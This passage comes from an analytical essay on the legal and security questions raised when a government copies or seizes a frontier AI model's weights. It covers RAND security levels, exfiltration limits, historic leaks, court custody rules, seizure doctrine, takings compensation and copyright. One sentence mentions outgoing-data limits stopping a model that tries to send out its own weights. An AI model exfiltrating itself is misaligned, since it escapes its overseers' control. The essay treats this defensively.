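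The few known leaks also suggest that sharing weights with more holders increases the risk of a leak. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week a download link appeared on an internet forum. In 2024 the French company Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of a customer that had early access. In both cases the weights seem to have leaked through someone the developer had trusted with a copy.

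The government could help protect the developer's site instead of taking a copy. If this cut the developer's yearly risk from 5 percent to 3 percent, the total risk would be 3 percent, the same as with exclusive custody, and no one would have to delete the weights. If the agency still needed a copy, the total risk would be about 5.9 percent. To take a copy without raising the total risk above 5 percent, the government would have to cut the developer's risk to about 2.1 percent.

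The June memorandum on AI in national security already directs agencies to protect frontier models, and the data centers that run them, from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), suggests several ways the government could help developers with this. Intelligence agencies could warn laboratories about specific threats, though laboratories need staff with clearances to receive classified warnings. Government hackers could also attack a laboratory's defenses to find weaknesses. Gekker and two co-authors work for a company that sells such tests, yet they expect the government's tests to be better than commercial ones, which counts in the proposal's favor.

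Even with government help, the developer can't cut all its servers off from the internet, because customers need to reach its model there. An agency can isolate its own copy, which is the best reason to believe that its risk would be lower than the developer's. If it doesn't isolate its copy, the seizure could easily do more harm than good. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly warns that a government-run AI project without enough security could damage national security more than leaving development with the companies.

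### RAND's security levels

Discussions of how well a laboratory protects its weights usually use terms from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and skill and describes the security needed to stop each group.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
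|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, commercial security software, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack at random | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices nearby, four independent layers |
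| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Strong protection against one doesn't make up for weakness against another. One item on the list is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", so thieves could steal the weights from a seized copy on a poorly guarded server, however well the developer protected its own.

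In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In 2026 Gekker and colleagues estimated that it was still at least five years away. The experts agreed about the lower levels but differed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Estimates of the yearly risk of theft by a foreign state are therefore mostly guesses.

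The levels remain in use, and Gekker and colleagues mention efforts to turn SL5 into a formal standard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the scheme to the techniques and know-how behind a model, listing 44 ways to steal them and defining five matching levels. Such secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. Agents who seize a developer's inference code and training records along with its weights must protect these secrets too, and an air-gapped room does little to stop a technician from describing the training method to a friend.

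Outsiders have little way to check how secure the developers are. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that laboratories' security levels are not public and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. RAND's benchmark rules that out from SL2 upward. Under its 2025 security policy, Anthropic aimed to stop most attackers but not state programs that specifically targeted the company, which puts its goal at roughly SL3. A stated goal is weaker evidence of security than an outside test of whether the company met it.

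A classified government site would meet part of the SL5 benchmark from the start, since RAND asks for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret intelligence. But it would meet only part, because a site can have guards, safes and cleared staff and still run the model on ordinary servers with common software flaws.

### What each protection stops, and what it costs

The cheapest protection is to keep few copies. An agency serving 10,000 users would have 66 copies to guard if every server held a full copy of the weights, but only two if eight servers shared each copy. Each server would hold an eighth of the weights, so a thief who got into one would have a useless fragment. But one broken server could stop its whole group, which is half the agency's capacity. The agency would also want at least one spare copy in another building in case of fire, and would have to guard that too.

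Encrypting the stored file protects it from someone who steals a disk. If the agency also splits the key among three officials so that any two can unlock the file, as a court could for a sealed copy, one dishonest official can't do it alone. But two of the three then have to be available whenever a server restarts, at any hour. The officials also have to keep their parts of the key safe, because RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids any backup method for recovering a lost key. An agency that lost two parts would have to get another copy from the developer.

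Encrypting the stored file doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the chips need the unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing partly protects them by doing the calculations in a sealed-off part of the processor. The processor can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. Gekker and colleagues consider this useful but doubt that it would withstand a sustained attack by a capable state, because it depends on dozens of components and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. Confidential computing also makes repairs harder, because it is designed to hide what the chips are doing, which engineers want to see when a model starts giving strange answers.

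An air gap stops attackers who break in over the internet, but attackers have crossed air gaps. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, whose control systems were not on the internet, and it probably arrived on a flash drive. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the computer it's plugged into. An air gap also means that staff have to carry every update in by hand and the developer's engineers can't log in to help. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, so users might have to wait days for a repair that would otherwise take an hour.

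The agency can also limit how much data leaves the site, which helps against an attacker who is already inside. Weights suit this defense because the file is enormous and the model's answers are small. Suppose that 10,000 people each receive 20 tokens a second, and that a token is about four bytes of text. All their answers together come to

10,000 × 20 × 4 = 800,000 bytes a second.

If the hardware lets out no more than that, 2 terabytes would take

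2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 800,000 = 2,500,000 seconds,

or about 29 days, and for all that time users would get no answers. A thief who wanted to go unnoticed and used 1 percent of the allowance would need almost eight years. Over an unrestricted 10-gigabit link, the same theft takes 27 minutes. The thief could halve his time by rounding the weights to 4 bits first, which would leave him with a somewhat worse model.

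The same limit would hold back a model that tried to send out its own weights. Gekker and colleagues want engineers to go further and prove mathematically that a network can't let out more than a set amount of data, whether the sender is a person or an AI agent.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. The limit in this example would barely affect an agency whose staff only read text. It would be a nuisance for one that has the model produce video, or whose testers need to take large recordings of the model's internal states off the site.

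Vetting is meant to catch threats among people with authorized access. Ordinary employers check criminal records and past jobs. A security clearance also covers debts, foreign contacts, travel, and anything else that could expose someone to bribery or blackmail. Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Koreans who got American technology jobs under stolen identities. The government already has a system for finding such threats, and few laboratories have anything like it. But clearances shrink the pool of engineers, especially where they exclude foreigners, and heavy restrictions make a workplace less attractive to the most sought-after engineers.

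Having fewer people to vet makes the weights easier to secure. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The crew of 15 that runs the model in the worked case is small enough to satisfy the first group. Few of them would need access to the weights file, since they can restart servers and watch for errors through software that doesn't give them access to the weights.

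Gekker and colleagues also propose a secure weight module, a machine that would make much of this unnecessary. It would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Prompts would go in and text would come out, but the chip would have no instruction for reading the weights back and no operating system for an attacker to take over. Breaking open the enclosure would trigger sensors that erase the contents.

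Nobody has built such a module. Banks and governments already use small sealed devices to hold encryption keys, but those contain fairly simple chips, whereas this module would need a full AI processor. The 2-terabyte model in the worked case fills seven of today's largest chips, so the module would have to enclose a whole server, or several modules would have to exchange data over encrypted links. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a finished module is several years from production, and they want it to slow the model by less than 10 percent. Firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against state attackers will by itself take between 18 months and four years.

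For a seized model, the larger drawback is lost flexibility. An agency that only runs the model would lose little by using a module that only answers prompts, but one that wants to fine-tune the model or study its internal states would need a second, less protected copy. Whoever controls the loading of weights into the module can also load them into other modules. If the agency shared control of the loading keys with a court, it couldn't secretly make more copies.

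Even a perfect module wouldn't prevent distillation, because users could still collect the model's answers and train another model on them. Gekker and colleagues consider this an open problem, though the risk is smaller for an agency with a few cleared users than for a company with millions of customers.

### The hacking tools that got out

The government has a mixed record of protecting valuable files. The worst publicly known loss involved software that, like model weights, worked as well for a thief as for its owner.

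In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA). Its most damaging release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, which could take over Windows computers through a flaw in their file sharing. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organizations had not installed it. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded payment. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya, a second attack that June, also used EternalBlue and cost its victims more than $10 billion.

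The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of some of them since at least March 2016, months before the first release. So more than one party may have had the NSA's tools while the agency was still relying on them. A foreign state that stole weights could also use them quietly for a long time. Microsoft could repair flaws that the stolen tools exploited, but nobody can fix every weakness that a stolen model might help an attacker find.

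Weights are easier to keep secure than hacking tools in two other respects. They are much larger files, whereas a person can carry a hacking tool out in a pocket or send it in an email. They also don't have to leave the building to be useful. Operators install hacking tools on computers in other countries, where the other side can find them, but a model can run for years in one room while its users see only its answers.

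The government has done better at keeping hackers out of its classified networks than out of its unclassified ones. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the background-check files of about 21.5 million people from its unclassified systems. (The files also list many cleared employees' debts and foreign contacts, which weakens vetting as a defense against the state that has them.) No comparable theft by hackers from a classified network is publicly known. The nearest case began in 2008, when a worm on an infected flash drive reached the military's classified systems, and the Pentagon spent 14 months removing it.

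The known losses from classified networks came mostly from people with permission to use them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with a clearance, copied hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic reports and carried some of them out on rewritable discs. The network Manning used had hundreds of thousands of users. Edward Snowden, who also held a clearance, took documents from the NSA in 2013. The quarter of a million diplomatic cables Manning copied came to less than 2 gigabytes. The worked case's model would fill nearly 3,000 of the discs Manning used, but a modern portable drive could hold it.

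This record offers limited reassurance, because the public hears only about thefts that somebody discovers and reveals. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

The government could probably guard a seized model better than its developer could if it kept the weights on one isolated network, gave very few people access and limited outgoing data. If an agency shared the model with other agencies and contractors, as the NSA had to share its tools in order to use them, its security record would probably be more like the NSA's.

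### How courts hold stolen secrets

Federal courts already take custody of valuable files under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A company can ask a judge, without warning the other side, to have a federal officer seize a misappropriated trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section on trade secrets, the judge may agree only in extraordinary circumstances, for example if the holder would hide or destroy the material after hearing about an ordinary court order.

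The court then keeps the material, and neither side may see or copy it until a hearing, which normally takes place within seven days. Until then, nobody may connect the storage device to a network unless both sides agree. Either side can ask the judge to have the contents encrypted. The officer may bring a neutral technical expert, but not anyone who works for the company that asked for the seizure.

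Most courthouses have nowhere suitable to keep seized weights. *Trade Secret Seizure Best Practices* (Lau, 2017), written for the research arm of the federal courts, recommends using an outside custodian at the applicant's expense. It also recommends that the applicant submit a chart comparing its own protections with the custodian's and justify any shortfall. Every electronic device should go in a Faraday enclosure, which blocks radio signals, so that nobody can reach the device wirelessly (Lau, 2017).

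Judges have used the Act sparingly. Holland & Knight's *Examining Ex Parte Pre-Trial Seizures Under DTSA* describes two orders. In one, the court told the marshal and a neutral expert to copy the files onto a storage device for the court and delete them from the defendant's computer. In the other, the court told the marshal to seize any device that might contain the secrets and temporarily change the passwords to the defendants' cloud storage. In *Shumway et al v. Wright et al* (2019), a federal judge in Utah found that part of a proposed seizure carried too great a risk of exceeding the Act's limits.

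The Act protects a secret's owner against someone who obtained it wrongfully, so it doesn't let the government take weights from the company that made them. A developer could use the Act against an engineer who left with the file, but would have trouble using it to recover a copy from an agency, because it exempts otherwise lawful government activity.

The custody rules would be more useful as a model for a sealed copy, but they would need changes. Lau's standard requires the custodian only to match the owner's protections. If the developer and the custodian each have a yearly risk of 5 percent, the combined risk is 9.75 percent, so the vault for a frontier model should be much more secure than the developer's own. The ban on network connections lasts only until the hearing, and a judge would have to extend it until the last appeal. Lau wants custodians to be available for at least three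 months. The steel case ended in less than two months, but the Pentagon and Anthropic were still in court seven months after their dispute began.

Lau would also like seizures to take no more than eight hours, to limit the disruption. Copying all 48 terabytes of the developer's stored files over one 10-gigabit link takes 10 hours and 40 minutes, so the marshal would need two links. Changing the cloud passwords first, as in the second case, would stop the developer from moving its stored files while the marshal worked, but it wouldn't affect the weights already loaded on the 500 servers.

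The Act also leaves it to the parties to ask for encryption, which a judge dealing with weights should order from the start.

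## Giving the weights back and paying for them

After the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in June 1952, Sawyer returned the steel mills. If the government had only copied a developer's weights, a developer that won a similar ruling would have nothing to get back, because it would still have its own files. It would want the government to delete the copy, but would have trouble confirming that it had.

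Courts faced this problem in 1919, when federal agents raided the office of the Silverthorne Lumber Company without authority, took its books and papers, and photographed and copied some of them. A judge ordered the originals returned. Prosecutors, who had learned from the raid what to ask for, then demanded the same papers by subpoena. The Supreme Court held in 1920 that the government could not benefit from its own wrong in this way. The ruling helps a company that fears prosecution, but it does less for an AI developer, because an agency can run a seized model for years without ever showing it to a court.

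### What a judge could order

In the closest recent case, Daniel Richman, a law professor and friend of the former FBI director James Comey, let the FBI copy all the files on his computer in 2017 for a limited purpose. The FBI later searched the copy under warrants, closed its investigation in 2021 without charging anyone, and kept the files. In September 2025 an agent searched them again, without a warrant, for evidence against Comey. That December, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly's opinion in *Richman v. United States* (reproduced on FindLaw) called the government's retention of the files "an ongoing unreasonable seizure".

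She ordered the government to return every copy and certify that it had kept none. It could first deposit one sealed copy with a federal court in Virginia, where investigators would need a warrant to reach it. She wrote that letting the government hold its own copy would not give Richman "adequate redress" (quoted in emptywheel's *Colleen Kollar-Kotelly's Baby-Splitting with Dan Richman's Devices*, 2025). The law professor Orin Kerr described the remedy as novel in *Searching Old Digital Haystacks* (2025). Other owners may get less. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted only part of a Washington Post reporter's request under the same rule (*In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises*, 2026).

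A judge might instead let an agency keep the weights but forbid it to use them, perhaps until an appeal is over. On 27 December Kollar-Kotelly (2025) barred the government from opening Richman's files or passing them on without her permission, except to delete one memorandum that it considered classified. Such a ban is easy to break. One of the original warrants had required the FBI to seal whatever fell outside the warrant's scope and not look at it again without a court order. An agent nevertheless searched Richman's data in 2025, after prosecutors assured him that it was legal.

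Whether a deletion order covers fine-tuned versions would depend heavily on its wording. Kollar-Kotelly's temporary order covered anything "obtained, extracted, or derived" from Richman's files, but her final order covered only material "directly obtained or extracted" from them. Under the final wording, an agency could argue that a fine-tuned version is derived from the weights, not extracted from them, and keep it. NACDL's *Abidor Rule 41(g) Motion*, filed for a man whose electronic devices the government had copied, says that the federal appeals court in New York reads the rule on returning property as not covering files the government created. The motion therefore also asked the judge to erase those files under the court's inherent power, and a developer should make the same request.

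A developer would have a good argument that an order to return seized weights should also cover any versions the agency fine-tuned from them. The FTC compares its deletion orders to disgorgement, an old remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their gains. Wilf-Townsend notes that disgorgement requires a causal link between the wrong and the gain, which is often hard to show when a little unlawful data went into an enormous training set. The link is obvious when an agency fine-tunes seized weights, because it could not have made the fine-tuned version without them.

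Test results are harder to deal with because they are largely the agency's own work and may show that the model can help someone make a pathogen. Few judges would order officials to destroy evidence of a public danger, and the testers would still remember the results if one did. A judge could instead follow the Silverthorne case and forbid the government to use the results against the developer, for example to justify a second seizure.

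### Why the developer can't check

Kollar-Kotelly gave the government until 15 December to certify that it had complied. That day the government lodged a complete copy of the files with a security officer in Washington, which her order did not allow. She learned of it from the government three days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Richman v. United States*. The government had also asked to lodge the files with a Justice Department security group, and she refused on 23 December. Four days later she moved the certification deadline to 5 January.

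This doesn't show that the government meant to cheat, since it was also asking her to clarify the order and said it had duties to preserve records and protect classified material. But Richman could not have found the extra copy himself. A developer would have an even harder time finding one if the agency kept the weights at a classified site that the developer's engineers could not enter.

Cloud providers' records can expose a developer that hides a copy, but an agency that runs a seized model on its own isolated network has no cloud provider whose records could reveal one. If it passed copies to other agencies, their records would be secret too. An employee who knew of a hidden copy could be prosecuted for telling the developer, although she could report it to an inspector general.

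A judge could appoint a neutral expert with a security clearance to inspect the site and report to the court. Proofs of secure erasure for the 40 servers that the agency in the worked case might buy would take about 11 days over one 10-gigabit link. The expert could then attest that those servers had been erased, but would still depend on sworn statements about copies elsewhere. The government might also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the expert from learning which other agencies had used the model.

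### Is copying a seizure?

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court says the government seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of it. A developer that still has the file on its own servers has to explain how the government interfered with its possession.

The government's best precedent is *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987). A police officer who had lawfully entered an apartment moved a stereo to see its serial numbers and wrote them down. The Court held that moving the stereo was a search but that recording the numbers was not a seizure, because the suspect still had both the stereo and the numbers. In 2001 a federal judge applied the same reasoning to files that the FBI had downloaded from a suspect's server in Russia, because the files were intact and the suspect could still open them.

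Kerr accepted this view in 2005, but in *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* (2010) he said he had been wrong. He argues there that the power to seize is a power to freeze things for later use by police, and that copying a hard drive does this as effectively as carrying it away. He compares police who copy a suspect's drive and leave him the computer with police who take the computer and promptly give him a copy of the files. Everyone agrees that the second group seized his data, and the only difference is who keeps the hardware.

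Kerr limits his rule in two ways:

- Copying is a seizure only if no government agent has already observed the information. The officer in *Hicks* was recording something he had seen, as an aid to memory.
- Copying is a seizure only if it departs from the data's intended path. A government mail server that copies an email in order to deliver it seizes nothing.

Weights fit this test well. Nobody observes them before copying them, and an agent reading one number a second would need about 63,000 years to read 2 trillion. The developer also does not intend its file to end up on an agency's disk. The result is different if the developer sends the government a copy for testing, because the developer meant the file to go there. Keeping the file past the agreed period would be easier to call a seizure.

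Paul Ohm, in a reply to Kerr's earlier article, argued that the Fourth Amendment protects a right to delete, meaning that an owner can destroy his property so that the police never get it. Kerr thinks ordinary seizure law can reach the same results without this legal fiction. For weights, though, Ohm's idea describes a real loss, because a developer that decided its model was too dangerous could delete all of its own copies and the government would still have one.

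Taticchi (2010), in *Redefining Possessory Interests*, proposes protecting an owner's right to exclude others from information, so that making any perfect duplicate would count as a seizure. He says the rule should cover corporations too. It would also matter to developers that volunteer their weights for testing, because someone who consents to a seizure, unlike someone who consents to a search that is already finished, can withdraw consent and demand the property back, unless the government has a warrant or another legal ground for keeping it.

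Kerr's reasoning is about collecting evidence, whereas an intelligence agency that takes a model wants to use it. The government could distinguish his argument on that ground, but probably not convincingly, since the Supreme Court has treated hauling away a family's mobile home during an eviction as a seizure. Taticchi's reasoning applies directly to the intelligence agency. The Richman ruling also supports developers, but it is one district judge's decision about a man's private and legally privileged files, and a judge might be less protective of a company's product.

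Even if copying is a seizure, the Constitution allows reasonable seizures. A court might accept one that an act of Congress authorized and a judge approved in advance. The developer would then need to bring a different claim, seeking money.

### Is copying a taking?

The most useful precedent for weights under the Takings Clause, the Fifth Amendment's rule on compensation, is a case about pesticide data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its products. A federal law let the EPA consider that data when a competitor applied to register a similar product, and disclose much of it to the public.

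Blackmun (1984), in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, wrote for the Supreme Court that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause to the extent that state law treats them as property. The right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, so an owner loses the property once others may use it. Monsanto's ability to keep using its own data did not matter, because the data's value as a secret lay in the advantage over competitors who lacked it.

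This is the best answer to the argument that a developer with its files intact has lost nothing. But the EPA's use of the data helped Monsanto's competitors. An intelligence agency that keeps the weights in a vault and runs them for its own staff does not sell AI or help the developer's competitors, so the government would say that the developer's competitive advantage is untouched. The developer would reply that it has lost a customer and the power to refuse. It could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which held that the government must pay when it directly appropriates personal property, in that case raisins. It is unsettled whether a court would treat copying a file as the same kind of taking.

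Monsanto won only part of its case, and the reason matters for any law that makes developers hand over weights. The Court divided the data by date of submission:

| Submitted | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing explicit | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for designated trade secrets | A taking if the EPA broke the promise and compensation fell short |
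| After 30 September 1978 | Only the limited protection in the amended law | No taking |

A company that voluntarily submits data in exchange for permission to sell its product, knowing the terms, can't complain when the government follows them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could set up such an exchange, since it would make release conditional on handing over weights on request. In *Horne*, however, the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for property, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A developer would want its model to be treated like the raisins, but the bill's sponsors plainly think it is more like the pesticides.

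A developer that submitted weights under an explicit promise of secrecy would be in the same position as Monsanto in the middle period. Executive Order 14409 directs the government to protect the secrets of developers that volunteer for testing. That might count as such a promise, but a statute or signed agreement would be safer.

A developer in Monsanto's position that won a takings claim would be paid, but the agency would keep its copy of the weights. The trial judge had forbidden the EPA to use the disputed provisions. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because Monsanto could sue for compensation under the Tucker Act, which lets people bring money claims against the United States.

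The claim also depends on the government having acted with legal authority. In the steel case, the Court noted that its earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials had taken unlawfully. So a developer would first argue that the seizure was void and that the government must give up its copy. If it lost, it would go to a different court and argue that the government must pay because the seizure was valid.

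### Three ways to work out the bill

Suppose the model in the worked case would earn the developer $200 million next month, after the cost of running it, and 10 percent less each month after that as rivals improve. Ignoring interest, its lifetime earnings would be

200 + 180 + 162 + … = 200 ÷ 0.1 = $2,000 million,

or $2 billion. All of these sums are invented.

If the government takes only a copy of the weights, the natural measure of compensation is a license fee, the amount a willing customer would pay to run the model on its own servers. At $200 a month for each of 10,000 users, that is $24 million a year. The developer might ask for more because the agency's copy gives thieves another target. If the model is worth $2 billion and there is a 3 percent chance each year of a theft that wipes out its value, the expected loss is at most $60 million a year. A real seller would include that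 in the price, but a court may well refuse to award money for a theft that hasn't happened.

The government might avoid this argument by placing an order under the Defense Production Act and paying the regular price. As Rozenshtein notes, the Act's regulations let companies reject priority orders from a buyer who won't meet their regular terms of sale or payment, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. But closed developers usually have no regular price for their models' weights, although they have one for the answers.

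If the government takes exclusive custody of a model and later returns it, the precedent is *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. The Supreme Court held that the Army owed rent for the plant and compensation for any lasting loss in the value of the company's customer base. Courts usually don't require payment for lost business because an owner can move and carry on elsewhere, but nobody could expect the laundry to build a second plant to use for only a few years.

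Six months of exclusive custody would cost the developer in the worked case

2,000 × (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ $937 million

in earnings, which is about the most that a tenant would pay in rent. The model would come back with $1,063 million of its earning power left, if all the customers came back too. If 40 percent had switched to a rival for good, the developer would lose another $425 million, and the total would be about $1.36 billion. It could lose less if it kept its customers on an older model in the meantime, as Anthropic tried to do in June 2026. The government would certainly point out that the laundry had no such option.

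If the government permanently deletes the developer's copies, it owes the full market value, here $2 billion. It could argue for less if the developer was free to train the model again. If retraining took four months and cost $500 million, the developer would also lose $688 million in earnings while it waited, for a total of about $1.19 billion, plus whatever it lost from customers who left. If retraining were banned, the government would again owe $2 billion.

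The government may owe nothing for deleting a model it considers dangerous. Courts have long held that the state can destroy a public danger without paying for it. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused compensation for oil terminals in Manila that the Army had blown up to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The agency that fears pathogens would rely on cases like this, and whether it owed $2 billion or nothing would depend on its evidence of danger.

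| What the government does | The developer's claim | Invented bill |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a bare copy for a year | Loss of the right to exclude, which courts might reject | $24 million, or up to $84 million with a premium for theft |
| Holds the model exclusively for six months | Loss of use, which is much harder to deny | About $1.36 billion |
| Deletes every copy and bans retraining | Loss of the whole property, unless the model is a public danger | $2 billion or nothing |

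An agency that only wants to use a model therefore has a strong financial reason to leave the developer's copies alone. The developer may prefer that too, since it can keep earning revenue while it sues.

### Whether copyright protects weights

If the government only copies the weights, another statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, may determine what it owes. The owner of a patent or copyright that the United States uses without permission can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, but can't stop the use. The statute also covers use by contractors acting with the government's authorization. If copyright protects weights, the government can in effect take a compulsory license and dispute the fee later.

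Copyright covers original works by human authors. A developer could argue that its engineers chose the training data, designed the model and wrote or selected many of the fine-tuning examples, and that the weights result from those choices. It could also argue that weights are a computer program, which copyright law defines as instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result. But an automatic process set every one of the 2 trillion numbers, and no engineer could say why any of them has its particular value. The cost of training doesn't strengthen the developer's claim, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that effort alone doesn't earn a copyright.

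No American court appears to have settled whether model weights can be copyrighted. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent a copyright notice to the software-hosting site GitHub about a program that helped people download the weights. GitHub removed the program, so the claim never reached a judge. Developers also have a reason not to press the claim too hard. When authors sue over training data, developers tend to argue that a model holds statistical patterns and not anyone's expression, and the same argument could leave them without a copyright in the weights.

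The copyright claim is much stronger for the inference code than for the weights, because programmers wrote most of the code. An agency that takes the code along with the weights would probably owe compensation for the code under Section 1498, even if a court decided that nobody owns a copyright in the weights. Section 1498 doesn't cover trade secrets, so a developer without a copyright in its weights would have to seek compensation for them under the Takings Clause.

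### When the secret is out

If the government's copy stays secret, the developer keeps most of its business. If the weights become public, any trade secret in them is lost, and no court can restore it. The developer could still sue the thief and anyone who knowingly bought the weights from him, but it would have little hope of stopping thousands of strangers from using the copies they had downloaded.

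The developer's claim against the government would depend on how the leak happened. If officials published the weights on purpose, the developer would have a fair chance of recovering their full value under the Monsanto ruling. If hackers stole them from the agency, the government would argue that it had taken only a copy and that the thief caused the rest of the loss. Compensation generally covers losses that the government intended or that followed directly from its action, so a theft caused by carelessness might not be covered. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but it doesn't compensate the owner or restrict an agency's internal use.

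Congress could fix the terms in advance. The pesticide law gave new data ten years of exclusive use. For other data, it made later applicants offer to pay the original owner for 15 years, with binding arbitration if the two sides couldn't agree on a price. Ten years is far too long for a model that loses a tenth of its earnings every month, but a similar law could set a license fee for each month that an agency holds the weights and a fixed payment if they leak from its site. The payment for a leak would have to fall as the model aged. In the worked case it would be $2 billion on the day of the seizure and

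2,000 × 0.9¹² ≈ $565 million

a year later. The agency would then have a reason to guard the file well and to delete it once it had no more use for it.
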